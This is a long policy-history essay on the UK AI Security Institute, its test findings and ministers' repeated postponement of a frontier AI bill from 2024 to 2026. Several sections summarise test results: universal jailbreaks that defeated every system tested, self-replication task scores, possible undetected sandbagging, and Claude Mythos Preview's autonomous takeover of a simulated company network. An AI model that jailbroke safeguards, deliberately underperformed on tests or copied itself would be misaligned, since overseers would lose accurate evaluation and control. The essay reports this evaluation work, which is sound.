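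Only circumstantial evidence links the change to Washington. Kyle spoke three days after Vance and made a point of saying that US companies "have shown the lead" on security risks. He had little reason to rule out work on freedom of speech, since none of the institute's published tests involved policing speech, but Vance had just promised in Paris that American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship". Ministers were also postponing the frontier AI bill in the same months, partly to align with Washington, according to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*. Ministers therefore probably chose the words with an American audience in mind. The evidence does not show that they changed what the institute tested to please that audience, and Kyle's insistence on testing every leading model suggests they did not.

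### One year on

The UK government published its latest progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), on 29 January 2026. Ministers reported that they had met 38 of the plan's 50 actions. In a passage on the institute in the safety chapter, they called it "world-leading" and listed its £240 million in funding, its staff numbers and the number of models it had tested. Elsewhere they mentioned its research with the National Cyber Security Centre on secure computing, and the former OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic staff whom a new government recruitment team had helped bring in.

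Ministers also listed the institute's publications, including the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, ten papers at a leading AI conference and a study in the journal *Science* of how AI persuades people, and wrote that these had "cemented AISI's role as a global reference point for AI safety". The persuasion study gives some support to Kyle's assurance that the institute's work would not change, since it shows that research on AI's social effects continued after the name change. But ministers did not report any findings from the study or the *Trends Report*. This was branding, even more so than in January 2025, when it had come with a promise of legislation.

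Ministers had planned to consult on a law and make the institute a statutory body in spring 2025, but they mentioned neither plan in the progress report nine months after that spring. They had supported the institute and helped it grow, as the wording of Clifford's recommendation asked, but they had not given developers the quick clarity about regulation that he called essential.

The argument linking security to growth outlasted both Kyle's department and the Starmer government. In October 2026 Andy Burnham's chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million for the institute. HM Treasury's announcement, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), repeats the argument in Kyle's statement that Britain will gain economically from AI only if it can withstand the threats AI creates, and that spending on security gives investors the confidence to build there.

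## The frontier AI bill under the Starmer government, 2024–26

Labour won the July 2024 election promising binding rules for the largest AI developers, but Keir Starmer left office two years later without having introduced the bill. His ministers changed both their reasons for waiting and how they used the institute. Peter Kyle intended the bill to strengthen the institute, but by 2026 ministers were citing the institute when peers asked why there was no bill.

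### Kyle's plan

In February 2024, when Kyle was Labour's technology spokesman, he said a Labour government would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share information about their testing, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. Labour's election manifesto in June, quoted by Computer Weekly, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government repeated the commitment in the King's Speech on 17 July, but Bird & Bird noted that neither the speech nor its briefing notes explained what the new requirements would be.

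At a Financial Times conference that November, Kyle said the voluntary agreement on testing was "working, it's a good code", and that the bill would make such agreements with the leading developers legally binding. The bill would also turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. He wanted it to have "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens", according to the Financial Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*.

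Press reports differed on the timetable. In the Slashdot excerpt, Kyle promised to present the bill in the current parliament, which can run until 2029, so ministers would still have time. Tech Monitor wrote that he would present it in the current parliamentary session, which ended in spring 2026 without the bill. Both reports said Kyle expected to legislate within about a year, which he did not do.

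On 3 December Kyle gave evidence to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The next day Hersey (2024) reported in *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law* that Kyle had told lawmakers the law would not impose tougher conditions on safety testing than the voluntary code. He said any legislation would be broad, to avoid "over-regulation".

The law would have been modest, mainly preventing companies that had agreed to testing from changing their minds. Kyle cited no test results in these reports of his case for it. The institute had shown in May 2024 that simple jailbreaks got past the safeguards of the models it tested. That was a reason to ask developers for more than they had already promised, but Kyle had ruled out doing so. He based his case on the success of voluntary testing, which his colleagues later cited to explain why they could manage without a law.

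The Tony Blair Institute thought even a narrow bill would be hard to write. Its paper *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* reported the same two aims, binding commitments and an independent institute, but warned that nobody agreed on which risks were most pressing and that it was very uncertain how best to test future systems. AISI existed to reduce that uncertainty, so its findings could have made a practical difference to the drafting on this point.

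### The postponements of 2025

Ministers missed their own spring 2025 deadline for consulting on the bill and making the institute a statutory body. City AM attributed the delay partly to a wish to stay aligned with Washington.

Ministers gave different reasons in Parliament. On 29 April Lord Vallance, the science minister in the Lords, told peers that the government remained committed to AI legislation and was "continuing to refine our proposals" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He wanted the proposals to be proportionate.

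By 21 July he was promising a consultation but gave no date. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who has long campaigned for a general AI law, said he had hoped to read the consultation over the summer. When Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked why ministers were not acting more urgently, Vallance agreed that the issue was urgent but said a bill needed due consideration and it would be "very wrong to try to rush this", according to Parallel Parliament's record of the day.

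Vallance also described a broader bill than the one Kyle had outlined. He called it "a more widespread AI Bill" and said it would "go across" sectors, while existing regulators would still oversee most AI systems. A bill dealing with AI more generally would involve many more departments and interest groups than one for a handful of developers, so it would probably take longer. Vallance did not say why the government had widened it.

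His only comment on Washington was that AI was a global issue and Britain had to tackle it with the United States and the EU. This is consistent with the newspaper account but does not confirm it, because a minister can want to coordinate with an ally without giving it a veto.

The institute came up when Viscount Colville, a crossbench peer, asked about compulsory testing. He said Google had released its Gemini 2.5 model in March without the promised safety card, which would have explained who tested the model and how. He asked whether this added to the pressure to put safety testing "on a statutory basis".

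Vallance answered that safety was very important. "That is why we formed the AI Security Institute," he said, and described how it worked with companies to find vulnerabilities in their models. He did not mention Google or say whether testing should be compulsory.

This was a substitute use, and a weak one. Colville had complained that a company had broken a voluntary promise about transparency. Even if the institute tested Gemini 2.5 thoroughly, the public would still have had no safety card, because the institute reports its findings on individual models mainly to their developers and to ministers. To answer Colville, Vallance needed to say what happens when a company breaks such a promise.

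### Kendall's department

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as science secretary in September 2025. Baroness Lloyd, a junior minister who spoke for the department in the Lords, was less definite than Vallance, who had said in July that a consultation "will be launched". On 17 November Lloyd said that the government did not speculate about legislation in future sessions and that she could not confirm the timing of "any such Bill". She promised to keep Parliament informed about the timing of "any consultations".

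Holmes complained that Labour had adopted the Conservatives' "wait and see" policy and asked for a cross-sector bill "right now". According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025), Lloyd reminded him that regulators already dealt with AI in their own fields.

A Labour peer then asked whether the government was stress-testing the threat from people who misuse AI, and whether the lessons would inform future legislation. Lloyd said that the institute had been set up to provide "exactly this kind of evidence", that it had tested more than 30 frontier models, and that its research would "continue to inform our approach". Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) shows that she did not address the part of the question about legislation.

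Peers pressed ministers again in the winter debates, including one in January 2026 on keeping advanced AI safe and controllable. In *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, Holmes wrote that the government had itself indicated that frontier AI needed targeted primary legislation, meaning an Act of Parliament. He was campaigning to persuade ministers, but his summary of their position matches what Kyle and Vallance had said.

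On 26 March 2026 Holmes asked when ministers would legislate for the AI growth lab, a scheme to let companies try out AI products under temporarily relaxed rules. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, then asked about superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. He supported proportionate regulation, but he thought the danger of losing control of such systems, especially in defence, called for "some legislation". Lloyd told him that the growth lab was a separate matter and pointed to the institute's testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Lab* (2026).

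In the same exchange, Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat, linked the government's reluctance to legislate to its removal of "safety" from the institute's name (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The new name is weak evidence of that reluctance, since the institute's testing continued much as before.

### A bill for growth

The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no frontier AI bill. When peers later asked about AI legislation, ministers cited the regulating for growth Bill.

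Lloyd described it to the Lords as a way to create "cross-economy sandboxing powers". A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a new product under a regulator's supervision, often with some of the usual rules suspended. Lloyd said that many existing laws assume a human will be driving the vehicle or crewing the ship, and that those laws may need to change before companies can test machines that do these jobs.

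There is a reasonable case for such a bill, but its purpose differs from that of the one Labour promised in 2024. Kyle wanted to place duties on the companies that build the most powerful models, while Lloyd was offering companies in every sector a way around rules that hinder them. She described no requirement for developers to let anyone test their models. Clement-Jones worried that the bill might remove protections permanently. He said that, according to the government's briefing notes, ministers could disapply a law for good after a successful trial.

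### The debate of 4 June 2026

Holmes secured a one-hour debate in the Lords on 4 June to ask what ministers thought of the case for a cross-sector AI regulation bill. Seventeen peers spoke before the minister, most for about two minutes, and Parallel Parliament's transcript shows that a clear majority favoured some kind of new law.

Much of Holmes's own case concerned harms that the institute does not test for. He spoke about young people whom recruitment software rejects without their knowledge, and about creative workers whose material AI companies take without permission or payment. The institute's work matters more to the narrower question of what to do about the most capable models, and four of the seventeen peers brought it up.

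Two of them were thinking of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had shown to selected organisations that spring but had not released to the public because of its hacking ability. Lord Young, a Conservative, said that Anthropic had referred Mythos to the institute for a safety evaluation, which he said showed that "AI companies have a commercial incentive to prioritise safety". He concluded that Britain did not need a cross-sector regulator, and that one would favour large companies, which could afford compliance departments, over small ones.

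Lord Watson, a Labour peer, drew the opposite lesson from the same model, though he did not mention the institute. Anthropic had held Mythos back, he said, but "a more blindly profit-driven company or hostile actor" might not do so next time. He thought the most serious risks arise when a company builds a model, and that regulating AI only where people use it does not address them.

Young's example shows that one company saw an advantage in outside testing, but not that every company will, or that the same company will when a rival is about to release something better. Watson did not name a developer that had behaved as he feared, so he too was arguing from a possibility. But a law would exist to deal with that possibility, and Young's argument contains no reason to rule it out. If incentives do lead every serious developer to cooperate, a duty to cooperate would add little to their burden.

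Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, made the most direct use of the institute. He said it was the only government organisation outside the United States to have received Mythos for safety testing. He warned that a future government that shared President Trump's view of AI governance "could decide overnight to repurpose it or even shut it down altogether".

Tarassenko had drafted a private member's bill to prevent this, but it was not drawn in the ballot that decides which peers get time for their bills. The bill would have made the institute an independent statutory body responsible for testing advanced models before and after release and advising the government and Parliament. He wanted this in place by 2028. He said that Anthropic put the chance of AI improving itself by then at more than 50%, and that an independent institute could advise on whether systems designed by other AI systems were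 safe to use or should be banned.

This was a justifying use, but it relied on the institute's access to Mythos rather than on anything the testers had found. The proposal was not radical, since ministers had promised the institute the same status in January 2025.

Two Conservatives cited the institute as proof that their party's approach had worked. Lord Harper, who had served in the previous government, called it "the thing that we are doing well". He wanted a short law requiring existing regulators to follow a set of principles on AI. Lord Markham, who spoke from the opposition front bench, said that the Conservatives had set up the institute to test models "for the reputable producers of AI". He meant this as praise, but "reputable" also describes the limit of voluntary access, since the institute can test only the models of companies that consent.

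Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, asked her own party's ministers when the consultation would start, whether they would regulate AI at the point of development as well as the point of use, and whether they would make it compulsory to test high-risk AI before release. She believed the United States had just done so through an executive order President Trump signed that week, which she said compelled developers to submit frontier models for review. Lord Taylor, who sits outside the parties, understood the American scheme to be voluntary. He asked ministers to copy it but make it "mandatory, not voluntary".

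### Lloyd's reply

Lloyd said that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, by regulators who know their own sectors. Ministers had written to 19 of them in January to ask how they would enable safe innovation with AI. She said that Harper, Tarassenko and Markham had all mentioned the institute, "and I heartily agree with them".

The three men had disagreed. Tarassenko wanted an Act to make the institute independent, Harper wanted a law for regulators, and Markham was wary of "tying our hands behind our back". Lloyd agreed with their praise but did not address what they wanted done. She called the institute world-leading and said that it had tested over 30 models and that its findings had led Anthropic and OpenAI to strengthen their safeguards. She promised the institute funding but did not mention statutory status.

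Her statements about the institute were mostly accurate. Developers fix faults that its testers find, as its former director had reported. The total she gave was probably out of date, since she had given the same figure, more than 30, in November, before Mythos existed. Her claim that the institute's findings enabled Britain "to stay one step ahead of the risks" went further than the evidence. Finding weaknesses before a model's public release is valuable, but it does not show that the testers found them all or that the developer fixed every one. She also mentioned that the institute had published findings on Mythos, but did not say what they were.

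Lloyd did not answer Alexander's question about compulsory testing or say when the consultation would begin, although she had offered at the start to write to anyone whose point she missed. With seven minutes left, Harper stood up again and said that the government had dropped its original commitment and that he had not heard anyone explain why.

She answered that AI is a general-purpose technology and that regulators understand the risks in their own sectors. She did not dispute that the government had dropped the commitment.

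This is a good argument against one large law for every use of AI, but not against the bill Labour had promised, which concerned what a few companies do before anyone else has access to their models. A medicines regulator can check an AI tool that hospitals use, but it has no particular reason to know whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power station, and no obvious authority over the American company that built it. The Conservative government had conceded much the same point in February 2024.

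The wording of the debate made it easier for Lloyd to avoid this. Holmes had asked about a cross-sector bill, and Harper wrongly described the original promise as cross-sector too. Watson had put the question accurately, asking why ministers had abandoned binding rules for the most powerful models in favour of regulation at the point of use, but Lloyd did not answer that version.

### The question of 16 July 2026

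Six weeks later a peer listed only as non-affiliated in UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) asked about AI in the United Kingdom. This time the minister brought up the institute herself, in her opening answer. After mentioning the growth bill, she said "our world-leading AI Security Institute" gave the government the best understanding of what models can do.

The peer accepted that the institute did important research, but said it had no powers to compel companies to engage with it or to protect the public from serious risks. He said that AI "does not wait" and asked when there would be regulation.

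According to Westminster Brief's transcript, the minister agreed that the government relied on the institute's advice and said, "Our approach is that we will legislate where we need to." Her example was the Online Safety Act, which Parliament passed in 2023 under the Conservatives. She said nothing about the institute's lack of powers.

Another peer asked whether Britain would follow Australia, which he said was adopting mandatory standards for AI. The minister talked about data centres, training for 10 million workers and the benefits of AI for teachers, and repeated that regulation should fit the context. Near the end, a peer argued that regulating sector by sector would leave gaps in accountability that an AI bill could close. The minister replied that Britain was "extremely fortunate" to have the institute to advise it, and that ministers would always look for gaps in the law and "act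 if we need to".

By July, the institute's work had become part of the government's reason for waiting to legislate. In June, Lloyd had praised the institute and explained the absence of a bill in separate parts of her speech. In July, the minister linked the two, saying that the institute monitors the risks and advises ministers, who will legislate if they see a need.

Nobody outside government could tell when that condition had been met, so it was not a sensible way to decide. Ministers had not said which finding would count as a need, although the Commons science committee had asked them to in 2024. Much of the institute's advice is also private, so a peer who suspects that it has already identified a gap cannot check. The peer who asked the question had also just pointed to the institute's lack of powers, a gap that can be seen without technical advice.

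One peer asked whether "the new Prime Minister", the incoming Andy Burnham, knew of and supported the policy of leaving AI to existing regulators. The minister's reply covered regulators' funding and skills but did not mention Burnham. Within a week, Burnham was in office and breaking up the department responsible for the bill, and peers were asking an urgent question about his plans (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*).

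### Compulsory testing

In September 2026 the Guardian reported that the government had begun work on compulsory testing of models before launch and had then let it lapse. Ministers had not mentioned this work in the Lords in June or July, even when Alexander asked them directly about making tests compulsory.

If the report is right, Lloyd's explanation in June was incomplete. The belief that regulators should deal with AI at the point of use cannot explain why the government started work on testing at the point of development, or why it stopped. The report would also mean that people in government at some stage thought voluntary access was not enough, while ministers were citing its results to peers who wanted a law.

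In these exchanges, ministers justified postponing the bill by saying that they were refining their proposals, that a rushed consultation would produce a bad law, that they could not discuss future parliamentary sessions, and that AI has too many uses for a single approach. None of these reasons was based on the institute's test results, and all would have applied equally if its findings about frontier models had been much better or much worse.

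Burnham's ministers have not settled the matter. In October they proposed amending a cyber security bill to let them inspect AI companies and test their systems, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). But in December the business secretary rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

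## The Frontier AI Trends Report and the winter debates, 2025–26

On 18 December 2025 the AI Security Institute published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first broad account of its test results. The report draws on two years of work with more than 30 models, and people debating the frontier AI bill could now quote it. Ministers answered questions about advanced AI in the Lords on at least five days over the next seven weeks, and they mentioned the institute each time but rarely its results.

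### What two years of tests showed

The models in the report came out between 2022 and October 2025. The institute wanted to show trends rather than rank companies, so it did not name the models or their developers. Staff normally gave a model ten attempts at each task, then averaged its success rates across tasks. A model that solved one task nine times in ten and another once in ten would score 50% across the two. Many of the charts plot the best score any model had reached by each date, so they show the frontier rather than the typical model.

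The institute thought its scores might understate what the models could do, because it often could not train them further and did not give them as much computing power as they could have used. When staff spent two weeks improving one leading model's tools and instructions, its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. But controlled tests leave out practical obstacles such as cost, so a high score does not guarantee success in the real world.

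The best models completed 50% of apprentice-level cyber tasks on average, up from under 9% in late 2023. These tasks suit someone with one to three years in the profession. In 2025 the institute tested the first model to complete any expert-level task, which usually takes more than ten years' experience. Models did much worse when they had to carry out a long attack in stages. The institute built a simulated network with nine flags to find and published results for the first three. Success rates were low on all but the easiest of these.

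The report's best-known figure is its estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. Staff measured length by estimating how long each task would take a human expert, then found the length at which a model succeeded half the time. That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025.

At that rate, the length grows by a factor of 2^(t/8) over t months. Over 24 months it grows by a factor of 2^3, or 8, so if models can manage one-hour tasks today, they would manage eight-hour tasks, a full working day, in two years. The formula also fits the past. Early 2023 to mid-2025 is about 30 months, which gives a factor of 2^3.75, or about 13. One hour divided by 13 is between four and five minutes, consistent with a starting point of under ten minutes.

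The institute called eight months "an estimated upper bound", which makes the figure more worrying because the real doubling time could be shorter. If it were six months, the one-hour task would become a sixteen-hour task in two years. The institute published a faster doubling time in May 2026. It also warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast. Its summary said more loosely that "performance in some areas is doubling every eight months". Success rates cannot keep doubling for long, since a model that already succeeds half the time can double its score only once.

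The biology figures are also easy to misread. The best models beat PhD-level experts by up to 60% on a private set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions, which means a score of about 61% against the experts' 38%. In a separate study, more relevant to the risk of misuse, people without scientific training wrote instructions for viral recovery, a laboratory procedure. Those who used AI models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable version as those who used only the internet. Models still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish.

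The institute also tested whether models could carry out some of the steps needed to copy themselves across the internet, such as buying computing power or passing an identity check to open a financial account. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 such tasks. By summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The tasks were simplified, and models were weakest at the later stages, such as keeping a copy running. The institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had no evidence of one trying to copy itself unprompted.

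The institute's results on safeguards were mixed. It found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But some systems had become much harder to break. In one test of defences against biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to find a publicly known attack and apply it. Against another leading system, released six months later, finding a new attack took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

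Basic jailbreaks still worked on other recent systems, and safeguards were often much easier to bypass for requests outside biology. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were especially hard to protect because users can easily remove the safeguards and the developer cannot restore them.

The institute found almost no relationship between models' general ability and their resistance to attack, with ability accounting for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. It concluded that the strength of safeguards depended mostly on how much effort and money developers put into them.

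That conclusion was the most relevant one for the frontier AI bill. If better safeguards depend largely on what a company chooses to spend, a legal duty might make the less careful companies spend more, whereas a law could do little to speed up a scientific breakthrough. Ministers could reasonably reply that the best-defended systems had improved without such a duty, partly through voluntary work with the institute. But that reply does not address the developers who had made less effort, and the public could not tell from the report who they were. A new duty would also do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

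### The press release and the factsheet

The institute's summary began with how fast models were improving and put safeguards second. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reversed the order. Its account of the findings began by saying that safeguards were improving and that "huge strides are being made".

As proof, officials cited the time needed to jailbreak a model, which had risen from minutes to several hours "between model generations", a "roughly 40-fold improvement". The institute's summary also included the figure, but specified that it compared two models and applied to certain kinds of request. Officials left out both qualifications. A reader of the press release would reasonably think that AI models in general had become 40 times harder to break, when the comparison covered only one of the best-defended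 areas. The second model was also still jailbroken, and once someone shares a universal jailbreak, other people can use it without taking seven hours to find it themselves.

Officials gave the remaining weaknesses half a sentence, conceding that every system "remains vulnerable to some form of bypass" and that protection varied between companies. That is a mild description of an attack that gets accurate answers to a range of forbidden questions.

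Officials left out the self-replication scores and mentioned only "early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy". They added that no model had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour" in the tests. The institute had made the narrower claim that it had not seen models try to copy themselves unprompted or deliberately do badly in a test, and it acknowledged that its monitoring might have missed deliberate poor performance.

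In the press release, officials openly listed the gains in cyber, software and biology, with mostly accurate figures. They correctly said that the eight-month doubling time referred to task length, and explained that results from controlled tests were not predictions. They also said that the institute did not intend its report to make policy recommendations.

In its factsheet on the Frontier AI Trends Report, the UK government promised to use the report "to inform policy decisions" and listed what it was already doing about the risks. One item was letting existing regulators respond to how people use AI, "rather than adopting rigid, one-size-fits-all rules". The list did not mention the frontier AI bill, either as a plan or as something ministers had ruled out. Labour had promised to regulate only a handful of companies, so the bill would not have been a one-size-fits-all rule. The institute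 had provided no evidence on whether sector regulators could deal with weak safeguards at AI developers, so the factsheet did not connect the policy of relying on those regulators to the institute's findings.

### "Over 30 models" before the report

Ministers had been citing the report's headline number for some time. In October 2025 an MP asked how much compulsory pre-deployment testing would affect the risk to the public. Narayan did not assess that effect in his answer. He said the institute tested models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers and had tested over 30, and that capabilities had shown "a clear upward trend" over 18 months.

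He gave the number again on 10 December, eight days before the report came out, in a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, where MPs hold debates without voting. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the debate, called the institute's testing essential but said it relied on "companies' good will", and he asked for an AI bill. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, asked when the bill would arrive and whether it would require developers to have frontier models evaluated in advance. Shockat Adam, another independent, wanted a stronger statutory remit for the institute and complained that its change of name had narrowed its work.

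None of them could quote the *Trends Report*, but they did not need its figures, because they were objecting to the terms on which the institute worked, which were already public.

Narayan said he was "delighted" to hear MPs praise the institute. He called it "uniquely the best in the world" at working with developers and said its findings strengthened safeguards, according to the transcript at Parallel Parliament (2025). On the bill, he said the government did not speculate about legislation. He acknowledged Dodds's interest in new rules but did not say whether testing should be compulsory. Lloyd gave a similar response in the Lords six months later.

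MPs already had reason to doubt that the bill was coming. A week earlier Kendall had told the Commons science committee that she was thinking about specific areas where the government might need to act, rather than "a big all-encompassing bill". The House of Lords Library quoted her in its neutral briefing for peers' first debate of the new year.

### What peers took from the institute

Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened that debate on 8 January 2026. His question centred on a warning from the head of MI5 that autonomous AI systems might one day escape human control. The Library's briefing included one finding from the *Trends Report*, that some of the abilities a model would need to evade control were improving. It omitted the self-replication scores and said experts agreed that current systems could not undermine human control.

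Nobody in the debate mentioned the *Trends Report*, which was then three weeks old, but peers did discuss the institute. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, asked for it to have "greater autonomy and power". Baroness Cass, also a crossbencher, called it a step in the right direction but thought the country was at significant risk without a law. Lord Clement-Jones wanted "binding legislation with clear mandates, not advisory powers".

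Baroness Harding, a Conservative, objected instead that the institute was asking what models do and not what they should do. She wanted a commission like the one Mary Warnock led in the 1980s on human embryo research. That commission proposed a 14-day limit on experiments when scientists could keep embryos alive for only a couple of days. Harding was arguing that a country can settle a rule before the technology arrives, whereas ministers had argued since 2023 that they had to understand the technology first.

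Lord Hunt was the first to quote the report in these exchanges. On 26 January he asked how the government planned to regulate superintelligent AI and read out the institute's warning that, in a worst case, models behaving in unintended ways could lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". He used the same passage three days later when he opened a debate on an international moratorium.

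This was a justifying use, and Hunt quoted accurately. But the sentence he chose explains why the institute studies the subject, rather than reporting a test result, and the institute went on to call the outcome uncertain. Hunt could have cited a measured result, the rise from under 5% to over 60% on the self-replication tasks, though he would have had to add that the tasks were simplified.

For evidence on cyber attacks, several speakers turned to a developer rather than the Institute. Mohamed in December, and Clement-Jones, Earl Russell and Baroness Foster in January, cited Anthropic's disclosure that attackers had used its model in a large spying campaign. Mohamed and Foster said the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. The speakers probably preferred this example because a real attack is easier to explain than a success rate on apprentice-level tasks. But Parliament was then relying on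 a developer's account of its own product, even though it had a public body to test such things.

No one in these debates used the findings that safeguards depend mainly on developers' effort and that every system had universal jailbreaks, although these made the strongest case for the law Labour had promised. This is probably largely because members framed the discussion around machines that might escape all human control, which can make a badly defended chatbot seem a minor matter. Fairfax and Hunt both thanked ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligent AI, for its help.

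Lord Tarassenko's request came closest to the institute's actual position. On 29 January he said a moratorium would be unenforceable and called for a consultation on regulating general-purpose models. The consultation would consider giving the institute a statutory footing and "legally compelling AI companies to open up their models" for testing. Ministers had promised the consultation and the statutory footing a year earlier.

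### What ministers answered

Lloyd, answering for the government that day, told peers that close collaboration with developers had let the institute test more than 30 models, "and we think this is the best way to proceed", according to Parallel Parliament (2026). This is the clearest substitute use of the winter, because she presented voluntary testing as the preferred policy to people who were asking for something else.

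She could have defended that preference by citing Clifford's advice that any law should preserve the trust the institute had built up, but she did not. The number of models tested does not justify it either. It shows that many developers agreed to testing, but not how many refused, how much access the institute received or what developers did with the results. She thanked Tarassenko for his precise definitions but did not respond to his proposal.

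She ended by saying that Britain's ambition to lead in developing and deploying AI was the way to "keep us safest of all". *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) highlighted this as the government's answer to Hunt.

Lloyd had come closest to citing a result on 26 January, when a peer asked about the economic risks of superintelligence. She said the institute had reported "a sharp rise in AI capabilities over the past 18 months", with further growth "almost certain". This is a finding of sorts, but it probably did not come from the new report, in which the institute declined to make forecasts. Kyle had said nearly the same thing in Munich in February 2025, also referring to the past 18 months and using the words "almost certain". Narayan's answer in October covered 18 months as well. Almost a year separated Kyle's statement from Lloyd's,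 and ministers had still not put a number on the rise in capabilities.

In the same exchange, Lloyd said that sector regulators would oversee AI and that the institute's findings would give them the information they needed, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Narayan told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights much the same in February. In the UK Parliament transcript, he says the institute "complements the regulatory regimes we have" and often speaks to Ofcom, the communications regulator. This is a better argument than the count of models because it explains how a finding could lead to action without a new law, but it does not help much where no regulator has power over the developer.

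Lord Leong, a government whip who answered for the department on the other three days, was less careful. On 8 January he began with the usual points, that the institute had tested more than 30 models and that companies were using its findings to strengthen safeguards. When Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether regulating AI only at the point of use gave developers "a free pass", Leong replied that AI has several layers, including infrastructure, data and models, and asked, "At which level are we going to regulate?" Labour had already specified a level in its manifesto. Leong also told Kidron that he personally thought it would be very difficult to have one bill "to cover everything", according to Parallel Parliament.

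On 22 January Leong told peers that the government was making sure the institute did "all the necessary tests to ensure safety" before any product reached the public (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This was wrong, because the institute tests only some models, with the developers' consent, and does not certify any of them as safe. Eight days earlier Narayan had refused to tell an MP which leading developers had given the institute access before their latest releases, so peers could not even check whether testing took place before release.

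On 3 February, Leong misstated the institute's best-known figure. Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, had called for independent testing before and after release and asked when regulation would come. Leong said the government would legislate "where necessary". He then told Tarassenko that ministers had "empowered" the institute to test models against "clear red lines" such as self-replication and deception, and that it had carried out "more than 30 such tests" in the last couple of months (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The institute had in fact tested more than 30 models over two years. It had no powers, and the *Trends Report* set no pass mark for self-replication or deception.

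Leong may have misspoken. But a real red line would have mattered, because Parliament would have known which result would make the government act. The Commons science committee had asked ministers for this information in 2024. When Viscount Colville asked later in the exchange about copying a Californian law under which developers publish assessments of catastrophic risk, Leong talked about investment and training in AI skills.

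Across the five days in the Lords, ministers relied far more on the fact that the institute tests models than on what it had found. They did not quote its success rates, its doubling time or the 40-fold figure that officials had put near the top of the press release. They did make the relevant claim that its findings led companies to improve their safeguards. The *Trends Report* gives that claim some support, but it also presents evidence that every system remained breakable, which ministers did not mention.

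### Stock answers

Officials reused a few sentences across these written answers, although the format allows more time for detail than an exchange in the chamber. In October 2025 a peer asked whether the government had assessed the risk of superintelligent AI to national security. Lloyd replied in November that AI's growing capabilities might worsen existing risks and create new ones, and that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence. On 17 December, the day before the *Trends Report* came out, she answered a similar question with the same two sentences in the opposite order, and added that the institute's role was "to build an evidence base on these risks".

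Publishing some of that evidence made little difference to the wording of ministers' answers. In his April 2026 answer on compulsory safety assessments, Narayan repeated Lloyd's phrase about building an evidence base and again gave the number of models tested as "over 30". That was still true, but it would remain true however many more models the institute tested, so it could not show whether testing was keeping up with new releases. He also claimed that the institute's work reduced the risk "from day one", without saying by how much.

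An MP asked how adequate the government thought its current risk modelling was for frontier AI. Narayan replied on 5 March by describing the institute's purpose, which included making the evaluation of AI risks "more scientifically rigorous and reliable", but he did not say whether the modelling was adequate.

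## Claude Mythos Preview and the cyber tests of spring 2026

Throughout the winter, ministers had told Parliament how many models the institute had tested but rarely what it had found. In April 2026, they cited a specific result about Claude Mythos Preview and asked businesses to act on it. Anthropic had announced the restricted model on 7 April.

### The simulated network

The AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos and published its results on 13 April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. On expert-level hidden-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time.

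Each of those challenges tests a single skill. A real attack requires linking dozens of steps across many machines, so the institute also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to go from first exploring the network to taking it over, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

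Ten attempts is a small sample. If every attempt had the same chance of success, three successes would be consistent with a true rate between about 11% and 60%. Staff also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos was still improving as it approached the cap, so the institute expected better results with a higher cap.

Other features of the test made the attack easier than a real one. Staff told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, which lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems by itself once it had access to them. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

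Mythos failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is poor evidence of how well it handles industrial systems.

The institute advised organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems, configure them securely and keep thorough logs. It thought other developers would probably build models with similar abilities.

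### A doubling time of under five months

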